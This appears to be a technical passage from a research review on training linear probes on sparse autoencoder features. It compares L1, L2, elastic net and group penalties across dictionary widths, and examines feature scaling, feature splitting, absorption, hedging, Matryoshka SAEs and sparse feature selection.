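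| | W = 16,384 | W = 1,048,576 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: grows with ln W | 9.7 | 13.9 | 1.43 |
| L2, worst case: grows with W | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 |

If 1,000 examples were enough at the smaller width, these rates imply that the larger width would need about 1,430 examples with an L1 penalty and 64,000 with an L2 penalty. The theorems leave out constants, so only the ratios between these numbers are meaningful.

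The logarithm arises because L1, when features are uncorrelated, gives a feature a nonzero weight only if its association with the labels exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 4.1 standard deviations of an irrelevant feature's chance association, about 0.7 irrelevant features exceed it in a dictionary of 16,384, and about 43 in one of 1,048,576. Raising the threshold to 5.0 reduces the 43 to 0.6. A relevant feature then needs about (5.0/4.1)² = 1.5 times as many examples to exceed the threshold, close to the ratio of 1.43 in the table.

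In Ng's simulations, with 100 examples and up to 1,000 independent Gaussian features, L1's error hardly changed as irrelevant features were added, while L2's climbed quickly toward 50%. L1 also did better when every feature carried some signal but the amount halved from one feature to the next.

More labelled data does not remove the difference. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied logistic regression with more examples than variables. When s out of d Gaussian variables matter, every rotation-invariant method trained on n examples has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n. A method that favors sparse weights achieves order s × ln(d)/n. With 16,384 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 examples, these expressions are about 0.16 and 0.001. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*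 (2024) had already shown a similar gap for regression with noisy labels. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the problem comes from yes-or-no labels. If each training label were the exact probability that the example is positive, a rotation-invariant method could recover the true weights.

The lower bound for L2 is a worst case, and SAE features may be far from it. Like L2, the minimum-norm fit is rotation-invariant, yet its error in the latent-space example was 0.26 with 131,072 variables, where the best possible was 0.25. L2 does badly when the signal lies along a few low-variance directions among many others. The upper bound for L1 also depends on r, which may change with width. If a wider dictionary splits one relevant feature into fifty, the increase in the polynomial in r can easily outweigh the small increase in the logarithm.

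L1 also depends on the choice of axes. A concept is more likely to depend on a few SAE features than on a few of the raw numbers in an activation, which is a good reason to use L1 for probes on features and L2 for probes on activations.

### When L1 fails

A concept may be spread thinly over many features. Suppose 100 independent features contribute equally and together determine the label. Each then has a correlation of 0.1 with the label, which with 1,000 examples is 3.2 times the standard deviation of a chance correlation and below both thresholds above. A penalty strong enough to exclude the irrelevant features would also remove most of the relevant ones, and a weaker penalty would let in irrelevant features along with the relevant ones. When features outnumber examples, an L1 fit also generally has no more nonzero weights than there are examples, so a probe trained on 300 prompts could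 generally use at most 300 features from a dictionary of a million.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose two features are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 0.8 on them. The L1 penalty is 0.8 whether all the weight is on one feature or split equally, so L1 does not favor either. With near-duplicates, chance differences in the training sample determine which feature gets the weight. L2 favors an equal split, which has a penalty of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, compared with 0.8² = 0.64 for putting all the weight on one feature.

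The choice between near-duplicate features may hardly affect the AUC on similar prompts, since either feature gives almost the same score. It matters more to a reviewer who reads the weights, because retraining on a slightly different sample might switch the probe from a feature for toxins to one for poisons.

### Elastic net and group penalties

Zou, in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, names both situations, many more variables than observations and groups of highly correlated variables, as ones where L1 may do poorly. The elastic net adds the two penalties together:

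λ × (α × sum of absolute weights + (1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights)

The elastic net penalty is L1 when α = 1 and L2 when α = 0. Values in between still set many weights to zero, but they give identical features equal weights because the squared term is smallest when the weight is split equally. They also remove L1's limit of n nonzero weights.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a safety probe on SAE features from 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, using an elastic net with α = 0.9. It chooses λ by validation AUC, taking the sparsest probe among values within 0.002 of the best. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for including a small L2 term. It uses an elastic net to break down activations from models that control robots into concepts, not to train a probe,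 and found that adding a little L2 to pure L1 consistently improved the balance between safety and usefulness. The paper attributes this to concept directions that are not quite perpendicular, a problem that SAE features share.

A group penalty uses groups of features that someone has defined in advance:

λ × sum over groups of √m × √(sum of squared weights in the group)

Here m is the number of features in a group. The penalty keeps or drops whole groups and spreads the weight within each group much as L2 does. A natural way to form groups for an SAE is to match each feature in a wide dictionary to the feature in a narrow one with the most similar decoder direction. With a narrow dictionary of 16,384 features, a probe on a million features would have at most 16,384 groups to select from, so most of the added width would not increase the number of choices. This only works if the groups match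 the concept. If only one of 64 features in a group matters, the probe must include the other 63 as well.

### Feature scale as a hidden penalty

Every penalty on weights depends on the units of the features, so rescaling a feature changes its penalty, whether or not the researcher intends it. If a feature is multiplied by 10, the probe needs only a tenth of the weight to get the same effect. The L1 penalty on that weight is then a tenth as large, and the L2 penalty is a hundredth as large.

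Standardizing, the usual way to rescale a feature, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. A feature that is 1 on a fraction q of inputs and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). For q = 1/1,000 this is 0.032, so dividing by it multiplies the feature by about 32. The penalty for a given effect on the probe's output then falls by a factor of about 32 under L1 and about 1,000 under L2.

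Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derived how much ridge regression shrinks the weights of uncorrelated 0/1 features. Without noise, it keeps a fraction nq(1 − q)/(nq(1 − q) + λ) of an unscaled feature's true weight and n/(n + λ) of a standardized feature's, where n is the number of training examples, q is the fraction of them in which the feature is 1, and λ is the penalty strength. The table shows these fractions for 1,000 training prompts, with λ set in each case so that the most common feature keeps 90% of its weight.

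| Firing rate | Factor from standardizing | Weight kept, 0/1 values | Weight kept, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 9% | 90% |

Standardizing keeps the penalty from shrinking rare features, but it also keeps the penalty from reducing the noise they add. In this example, a standardized feature that fired on one training prompt adds as much variance to the test error as one that fired on a hundred. With 0/1 values, the feature that fired once adds about a hundredth as much as the other.

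This matters more as the dictionary gets wider, because most of the added features are rare. With standardized features, the total variance grows with the number of features, so a wide dictionary needs a stronger penalty. With 0/1 values, the rare features fade out by themselves. This is useful if they are irrelevant and harmful if the concept depends on them. If a hundred features that each fire on 1 prompt in 1,000 replace one that fired on 1 in 10, the penalty in the table cuts the score they give to a positive prompt from 90% of its proper value to 9%. (Such replacements are common in wider dictionaries and are known as feature splitting.)

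Standardizing also strengthens the built-in penalty from private features. In the earlier calculation for a million-feature dictionary, each of 1,000 training prompts had about 90 private features. With 0/1 values, c² is then 90, and a shared feature that fires on a tenth of prompts keeps half its weight even without an explicit penalty. After standardization, c² is about 90,000 and the shared feature keeps about 1% of its weight, so the probe works almost entirely by memorizing individual prompts.

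Under an L1 penalty, a feature's scale affects whether the probe uses it. Suppose the labels are balanced and a feature fires on k of 1,000 training prompts, all of them positive. If the feature is standardized, its association with the labels is about √k standard deviations, so it needs 17 firings to pass a threshold of 4.1. If features instead keep their 0/1 values, and the penalty is set so that the threshold is still 4.1 for a feature that fires on half of all prompts, the rare feature needs 65 firings. A feature that fires on 30 prompts about nerve agents, and on no harmless prompts, would therefore enter the probe with standardized features but not the one with 0/1 features.

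Larsson and Wallin show that, when noise is ignored, L1 treats features of every firing rate equally only if each is divided by its variance rather than its standard deviation. With noise, this scaling makes the chance of selecting an irrelevant feature approach 1 as the feature becomes rarer, which would be a serious problem in a dictionary of mostly rare features. No rescaling works for the elastic net, so they adjust the penalty on each weight instead. They suggest tuning the amount of rescaling. The best amount varied across three real datasets, and results on one were very sensitive to it.

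Real SAE features also vary in strength. A feature might have a value of 40 on one prompt and 2 on another, and a linear probe on raw values counts it 20 times as much on the first. Binarizing sets both values to 1. This prevents one very strong firing from dominating the score and removes differences in penalty between features with large and small typical values. But it also discards strength as evidence, so a passing mention of a pathogen can count as much as a whole prompt about one. The choice of threshold therefore matters, because values below it become zero.

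Binarizing doesn't protect rare features as they become more numerous, and they shrink as shown in the column for 0/1 values. Standardizing after binarizing reverses this shrinkage, but it also multiplies a weak accidental firing of a rare feature by the same factor of 32 as a strong one. Gallifant and colleagues found that binarization maintained or improved performance, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that it made performance worse.

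### Tuning the penalty at each width

To compare widths fairly, a researcher should tune the penalty separately for each dictionary. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the training prompts into five parts, trains a probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The researcher picks the penalty with the best average score, trains a final probe with it on all the training prompts, and scores that probe once on the test set. Every dictionary should use the same five parts, so that differences between widths don't come from different splits. The researcher should compute the means and standard deviations for rescaling from the four training parts alone.

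Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths for each logistic regression, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. With more than 128 examples, they trained on 80% and chose the strength with the highest AUC on the other 20%. For 13 to 128 examples they used six-fold cross-validation, and for 4 to 12 they held out two examples at a time. Neighboring strengths differ by a factor of 13, so the grid is too coarse to capture the increase of about 20% in the L1 threshold that a million-feature dictionary needed in the earlier example. It is unclear how much this hurts the probes, and the effect could differ between widths. Ng instead doubled the limit on the weights at each step, which gives a much finer grid.

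Penalty strengths from different papers are often not comparable. Some objectives average the loss over the n training examples and others sum it, so the same λ can differ in effect by a factor of n. Many software packages use C = 1/λ, so a large C means a weak penalty.

When a grid of λ values is too short, the best value in it is usually at one end. In the example where the new features carry no signal, the best λ is 4,096 for 16,384 variables and 262,144 for 1,048,576. A grid that stops at 10,000 would include the best value for the narrow dictionary but not for the wide one, so checking the grid at one width isn't enough. When a study covers many tasks, it helps to count how often the chosen λ is at an end of the grid for each width.

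The best penalty strength can fall at the end of the grid without causing a problem if the validation score has leveled off there. As an L2 penalty gets stronger, the weights shrink toward zero, but their direction settles on the difference between the average positive and the average negative example. The AUC depends only on the direction, so it stops changing. At the weak end, the score also levels off if the classes separate perfectly, but convergence to the maximum-margin classifier is slow, so the score can depend on when training stopped. The grid is too narrow if the score is still improving at the end, and the simplest test is to add a few more values.

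For L1, the strong end can be calculated. With labels of 0 and 1 and a loss summed over examples, every weight is zero once λ reaches

λ_max = the largest value, over all features j, of |Σ x_ij × (y_i − ȳ)|

where the sum runs over the training examples and ȳ is the average label. A search can start at λ_max, computed separately for each dictionary, and halve the penalty at each step. Fourteen values reach down to about λ_max/8,000. If the validation score is still rising there, the search should continue.

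## How feature splitting changes what a probe can learn

How much a penalty harms a probe depends on whether the dictionary represents the concept with one feature, several interchangeable features, or many features that each cover a small part of it. Width matters because wider dictionaries tend to split broad concepts into smaller pieces.

### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The SAEs ranged in width from 768 to 98,304 features, with the same sparsity penalty and amount of training text. The squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 at the smallest width to 1.14 at the largest. The first doubling of width cut the error by 0.50, but the last cut it by only 0.07. L0, the average number of features active per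 token, stayed between 42 and 44 from 3,072 features upward, so the wider SAEs in that range did not reduce the error simply by using more features per token.

To see what the extra features contribute, the team added the features of a 1,536-feature dictionary, one at a time, to a 768-feature dictionary. Adding a feature should improve the reconstruction if it carries information the smaller dictionary lacks, and worsen it if the smaller dictionary already covers that information, because the same part of the activation then gets counted twice. The outcome depended mainly on the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the added feature's decoder direction and the closest one in the smaller dictionary. The team called a feature new if this similarity was 0.7 or less. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask's write-up of the same experiment,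 gives the counts.

| Feature in the wider dictionary | Lowers the error | Raises the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Similar to an old one (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By this measure, 43% of the features were new, although the write-up's summary gives a lower overall figure of about 35%. Adding all 657 new features to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of features when they compared dictionaries of equal width, so chance differences between training runs explain few of the new features. The threshold separates new features from "similar" ones only roughly. Nearly a third of the similar features also lowered the error, and the team had to move the threshold to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

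One feature in the 49,152-feature dictionary fires on the phrase "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. The features that do have counterparts are either near-copies or finer versions of them. For example, the smaller dictionary has a single feature for days of the week, while the larger one has separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The direction of the single feature is close to the average of the separate ones.

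Some features in wide dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. A small dictionary might describe colored shapes with three features for colors and three for shapes, using two active features for each shape. A larger one can have nine features, such as "blue square", and use only one for each shape. A probe for "blue" would then need three features instead of one. Combination and splitting have much the same effect on a probe, because in both cases a concept that used to have its own feature now depends on several that rarely fire together.

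### Absorption leaves gaps in broad features

A broad feature can also remain in a wider dictionary but stop firing on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this problem feature absorption and studied it on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They trained a dense probe for each letter on activations from Gemma 2 2B, then searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the feature that best matched each probe. None of the SAEs had features that performed as well as the dense probes.

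In one of the narrower dictionaries, a feature for words starting with S reached an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of positives a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The feature fired on most S words the team tried but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the team removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

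The absorption rate is the share of words the dense probe gets right where the main features for the letter stay at zero and one other feature supplies the letter. Chanin and colleagues found that this rate rises with width and sparsity. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several features together supply the letter or where the main feature fires weakly.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured an absorption rate of 0.49 in a wide standard SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40. A probe restricted to the main first-letter features would therefore miss about half of the words that a dense probe classifies correctly. They also followed one concept across widths in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 features, one feature fired on "she",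 "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

The gaps left by feature splitting are a particular problem for safety probes, because a feature that appears to represent "dangerous pathogens" may never fire on the one pathogen that has its own feature. Anyone who inspected the broader feature's strongest examples would probably not notice the gap.

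### Why sparse dictionaries break up hierarchies

Splitting and absorption both follow from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a language model represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Every labrador is also a dog, so a dictionary with a feature for each direction needs two active features to describe a labrador. If the labrador feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, one active feature gives the same reconstruction. This lowers the penalty from 2 to 1 if it counts active features, or from 2 to √2 (about 1.41) if it sums their values. The dog feature then has to be inactive for labradors, or the reconstruction would include the "dog" direction twice.

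A narrow dictionary with no labrador feature can't reduce the number of active features by using a labrador feature in place of a broader dog feature. Absorption therefore gets worse as width increases, because each new specific feature can keep a broad one from firing on some of the inputs it should cover.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version for an idealized SAE, with a penalty on the sum of feature values and no limits on what the encoder can compute. In an optimal dictionary, no feature fires only when another one does. The proof gives a condition on each feature's direction and on the values that the other features take while it is off. For two features it can be written as follows. Subtract the mean from the second feature's values and divide by the size of the lowest result, so that "off" becomes −1. Then

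−cos θ must lie within the range of the second feature's values while the first is off

where θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range is the single point −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. A dictionary with separate dog and labrador features therefore can't be optimal, whatever the angle between them.

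Two arrangements satisfy the condition. Full splitting gives every breed its own feature and drops the general dog feature. Absorption keeps the general feature but narrows it to dogs whose breed has no feature of its own. In both cases, at most one of these features fires on any dog. Mutually exclusive categories usually meet the condition easily.

Splitting also has no natural end. If an activation uses two features, a third pointing in the activation's direction could represent it alone with lower loss, so with unlimited width the best dictionary has a feature for every distinct direction in the data. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a real SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found none that broke the condition. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and it doesn't predict how finely an SAE of a given width will divide a given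 concept.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Using a narrower dictionary to avoid absorption causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, the feature for one also represents part of the other.

Their simplest example is an SAE with only one feature and data with two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂. On 20% of inputs only f₁ is present, on 5% both are, and f₂ never occurs alone. Ideally the feature would point along f₁. If it tilts toward f₂ by an angle ε, the average squared error is

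0.20 × sin²ε + 0.05 × (1 − sin 2ε)

A small tilt adds about ε² to the error on inputs with f₁ alone and removes about 2ε from the error on inputs with both. When ε is small, 2ε is much larger than ε², so some tilt always reduces the total error. The error is lowest at a tilt of about 13 degrees, where the feature contains 0.24 times as much f₂ as f₁. In the SAE the team trained, this ratio was about a quarter.

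Reconstruction error causes the hedging in this case, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix it. If two concepts tend not to occur together and the dictionary has a feature for only one, that feature picks up a negative amount of the other. To measure hedging in real SAEs, researchers added 64 features to a trained dictionary, continued training, and checked how far the old directions had moved along the new ones. Across widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was far worse at 4,096 features and below, but it occurred at every width. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that hedging can also occur in a wide dictionary if its L0 is too low.

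A hedged feature may still fire on most of the right prompts, but its value partly reflects something other than the intended concept. The probe can't separate the two unless another feature represents one of them.

### Positives that activate only unseen features

Splitting hurts a probe most directly when a new prompt activates a part of the concept that no training prompt did. Suppose a dictionary divides the concept among m features that are equally common and never fire together, and the training set has n₊ positive examples. The chance that a new positive fires a feature that was at zero on all of them is

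(1 − 1/m)^n₊

The probe has no weight on that feature, so if no other active feature indicates harm, it scores the prompt like a harmless one. The table uses 50 positive examples. The last column gives the best possible AUC if none of the m features ever fires on a negative example.

| Parts (m) | Chance that a new positive fires an unseen feature | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.997 |
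| 50 | 36% | 0.82 |
| 200 | 78% | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.52 |

The number of positives needed grows in proportion to m. Bringing the chance down to 5% takes about three positives per part, or 600 for m = 200.

Real concepts rarely divide into equal parts. If one feature covers half of the positives and 199 others share the rest equally, a new positive has a 44% chance of falling under a feature that fired on none of 50 training positives. The probe then works on the common kind of request and fails on most of the rare ones, which may be more dangerous. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance uses only the training set. It is the number of the concept's features that fire on exactly one positive, divided by the number of positives. With 200 equal parts and 50 positives, the estimate is about 39/50, or 78%.

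This problem affects a dense probe much less, because the parts of a split concept tend to have similar directions in the activation. Suppose every pair among the 200 decoder directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Fifty positives would cover about 44 of the directions. A dense probe whose weights are the average of those 44 gives a score of 0.51 to the parts it was trained on and 0.50 to the others. This is an ideal case, since harmless prompts may share the common direction too. A whole-dictionary probe can't use these similarities because it treats the features for Monday and Tuesday as two unrelated inputs, so training on one doesn't help it detect the other.

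### Divided concepts and duplicated features under a penalty

Even when every part appears in training, a penalty makes a divided concept more expensive to learn. Consider ridge regression with squared loss, an L2 penalty of 10, features that are 0 or 1, and no constant term. The target is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. If a feature fires on k positives and on nothing else, the weight that minimizes

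k × (1 − w)² + 10 × w²

is w = k/(k + 10). With 100 positives and a single feature for the concept, this gives 100/110, or 0.91. If 20 exclusive features share the positives equally, each fires on only five of them, and the response to a positive is 5/15, or 0.33.

Duplication has the opposite effect. If 20 identical copies of the feature all fire on every positive example, each needs only a twentieth of the total weight, and the combined response is 100/(100 + 10/20), or 0.995.

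The penalty depends on the total squared weight needed to give every positive a response of r. With a single feature, the total is r². If the concept is split into m mutually exclusive features, each has to supply the whole response by itself, so the total is m × r². With m identical copies of one feature, each copy has a weight of r/m, for a total of r²/m. Splitting a concept into m parts therefore multiplies the effective penalty by m, while having m copies of its feature divides the penalty by m.

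L1 also penalizes division, but it doesn't reward duplication. The table compares an L2 penalty of 10 with an L1 penalty of 18.2, chosen so that both give the same response for a single feature.

| How the dictionary represents the concept | Response with L2 | Response with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 20 exclusive features | 0.33 | 0 |
| 20 identical features | 0.995 | 0.91 |

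Under this L1 penalty, a feature gets no weight unless it fires on at least ten positive examples, so the probe gives no weight to a concept that the dictionary has split equally among 20 features.

Shrinking every positive's score equally would leave the AUC unchanged. The harm comes from competition with other features. Suppose the training set also has 100 negatives, and a feature for requests for step-by-step instructions fires on 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. Ridge regression with the same penalty then gives these weights:

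| How the dictionary represents the concept | Weight on the concept | Weight on the instructions feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 20 exclusive features | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 20 identical features | 0.99 | 0.01 |

(For identical features, the first number is the total over all 20.) When the dictionary splits the concept, the probe relies mostly on the instructions feature, because its weight covers 80 positives, while the weight on each specific feature covers five. A harmful prompt that doesn't ask for instructions scores 0.17, and a harmless one that does scores 0.60. The AUC falls from 1 to 0.96, even though the 20 specific features together identify every training positive.

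Lowering the penalty from 10 to 0.5 recovers some of the loss, bringing the response of the 20 exclusive features, taken on their own, back to 0.91. But the weaker penalty also applies to every other feature in the dictionary, including thousands of irrelevant ones, so the probe picks up more noise. Standardizing the features raises the weights on rare parts and has the same drawback.

### When splitting helps

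Splitting is useful when the concept is narrower than the feature that represents it. A feature for toxic chemicals is of limited use to a probe for nerve agents because it also fires on questions about bleach and pesticides. A wider dictionary may have a feature for nerve agents alone. It may also represent concepts that a smaller dictionary lacks entirely, such as the individual chemical elements that Templeton and colleagues found in a larger dictionary but not in a smaller one.

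Splitting can also clean up a feature that mixed the concept with something else. In one test of hedging, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added one feature to a trained dictionary of 8,192 features. The new feature came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most along the new feature's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links. The "rel" feature had contained part of the style-sheet concept and lost it once that concept had its own feature.

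A simple calculation shows how these gains weigh against the cost of unseen features. Suppose the broad feature in a narrow dictionary fires on every positive and also on a fraction f of the negatives. A probe on that feature has an AUC of 1 − f/2. In a wider dictionary, m exclusive features replace it, and none of them fires on a negative. The AUC is then 1 − u/2, where u is the chance that a new positive fires an unseen feature. The wider dictionary does better if u is below f, which is approximately when

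m < n₊ / ln(1/f)

If the broad feature fires on 30% of negatives, splitting it helps up to about 42 parts with 50 positive examples and up to about 416 with 500. The right amount of splitting therefore depends on the number of labels as well as the concept, and a team with thousands of positive examples can use a much finer dictionary than one with 50. If the broad feature rarely fires on negatives, so that f is close to zero, almost any splitting makes the probe worse.

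### Dictionaries that keep broad features

Ideally a probe would have both broad and narrow features to draw on. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, aim to provide both by changing the training objective. Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and require several nested groups, each starting from the first feature, to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Leaving out a small term that prevents dead features, the loss is

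sum over group sizes m of ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. Their main dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If a feature for words starting with S is among the first 2,048 and the feature for "short" comes later, the S feature has to fire on "short" as well, or the smallest group will reconstruct that word badly.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE. It needed one feature to represent a first letter, while the standard SAE needed three on average. Its reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

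For a probe with an L2 penalty, keeping the broad feature solves most of the problem in the earlier example. Suppose the dictionary has one feature that fires on all 100 positives, in addition to the 20 exclusive ones. With a penalty of 10, the probe's response to a positive is 0.91, and the broad feature contributes 0.87 of that. A positive whose specific feature never fired in training still gets a response of 0.87, compared with 0 in a fully split dictionary.

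Published probing tests of Matryoshka SAEs mostly use a few selected features, so they don't test this prediction for whole-dictionary probes. Bussmann and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a text and trained a classifier on the most relevant feature, for 35 tasks covering professions, sentiment, language, code and news. The Matryoshka SAE beat the standard SAE of the same type at every L0 from 20 to 320, and at low L0 it beat all six other types they tested.

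They also compared dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, averaging over three values of L0. On almost all of their measures, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as width grew, while other types often got worse. Karvonen and colleagues similarly report that larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but can be worse at isolating a concept in SAEs without a built-in hierarchy. These results are good evidence that sparsity training, not width alone, causes much of the damage in wide dictionaries.

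Later tests gave broadly similar results. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data whose true features are known. Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features had the best probing scores despite poor reconstruction, but they did less well at low L0, apparently because many features died. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 features matched a newer design on probing tasks at one layer of a language model and beat it at another.

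The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow dictionaries, so they bring back hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the broad feature's encoder, and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso balanced the two by giving smaller groups less weight in the loss. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features and five groups, the smallest with 128 features, and multiplied the loss weight by a constant at each step from the largest group to the smallest. A constant of 0 gives a standard SAE, and 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

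Across ten training runs per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 gave better probing results than either extreme and kept absorption low. At that multiplier, the smallest group has about a third of the weight of the full dictionary. Results on one measure, which tests whether removing features can undo a misleading correlation, were better at higher multipliers, and the team could not explain why. A single multiplier is unlikely to suit every concept, because the right balance depends on how often the broad and specific concepts occur together.

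*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to Matryoshka training. It penalizes features with similar directions when they fire together, which reduced both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse. But Matryoshka training is already widely used. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, the public collection for Google's newer Gemma 3 models, uses it for dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 features. Width may therefore affect probes on these dictionaries differently from probes on the original Gemma Scope.

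## Choosing a few features from a very large dictionary

A k-sparse probe learns only k weights however wide the dictionary is, which avoids most of the problems of whole-dictionary probes. But the k features must first be selected, usually using the same small set of labelled prompts used to train the probe, and a wider dictionary contains more features that look useful by chance.

### Scoring the features

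Kantamneni and colleagues use the simplest selection rule, which scores each feature j by its mean difference between the positive and negative training prompts:

s_j = (1/n₊) × Σ f_j(x_i) over positives − (1/n₋) × Σ f_j(x_i) over negatives

The method keeps the k features with the largest absolute scores |s_j| and trains a logistic regression on those alone. The regression has an L1 penalty, so the final probe may use fewer than k features. Scoring takes one pass over the data, so it is practical even for a million features.

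A raw difference depends on a feature's scale. A feature with a value of 40 whenever it fires can get the same score as one with a value of 4 that fires ten times as often. Dividing s_j by the feature's standard deviation removes this advantage. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge that the raw difference can favor a feature that has large values but separates the classes poorly. They used it anyway because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that normalizing helps only when k is below 32.

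Another rule ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It ignores the feature's scale and can pick up relationships other than a higher value making the positive label more likely. Delisle and Tan (2026) chose 20 features this way for probes on four text classification tasks in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. An L1 rule instead fits an L1-penalized probe to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. Unlike the other rules, it accounts for overlap between features, so a near-copy of a feature already in the probe gets little or no weight.

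*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared these rules on the neurons of seven language models, with over 100 concepts to detect. The table gives the average F1 score on held-out data and the running time.

| Selection rule | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic (a standardized difference) | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
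| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Search for the best subset | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The L1 rule is the worst of the five real rules at k = 1 and the best at k = 8, probably because overlap matters only when a probe combines several neurons. The comparison slightly disadvantages the slower rules because, to save time, the team cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences (50 for the subset search) before applying any rule. The largest layers had 16,384 neurons, so the results don't show how the rules compare on a million features.

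### How good the best irrelevant feature looks

Even if a feature has nothing to do with the concept, its averages on the two classes will differ slightly by chance. In units of the feature's standard deviation, this difference is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard error

√(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

which is 0.141 for 100 examples per class. The chance that a normal variable lies more than t standard errors from zero is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among W irrelevant features, about W × e^(−t²/2) therefore exceed t, and this number falls to 1 at

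t = √(2 ln W)

The best irrelevant feature appears to separate the classes by 4.4 standard errors in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 5.3 in one of 1,048,576. With 100 examples per class, that is about 0.62 and 0.74 standard deviations. A relevant feature must exceed this separation to be ranked first. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide raises the threshold by only a fifth, which about 43% more examples would offset. The number of examples needed grows logarithmically with the number of features, as in Ng's result for L1.

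The formula gives slightly high values because it leaves out a factor in the normal tail. The next table uses more exact figures and shows the threshold for a feature to rank in the top 16 or 128.

| Features kept | W = 16,384 | W = 131,072 | W = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| k = 16 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| k = 128 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Keeping more features lowers the selection threshold but makes it depend more on dictionary width. Going from the narrowest dictionary to the widest raises the threshold by 21% at k = 1 and by 44% at k = 128. All of these figures assume independent features. Real dictionaries contain duplicates and dead features, which reduce the effective number of candidates.

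### Features that rarely fire

The normal approximation works for features that fire on a large share of the prompts. In a million-feature dictionary with an L0 of 100, the average feature fires on about one token in 10,000. For features this rare, the approximation can err in either direction.

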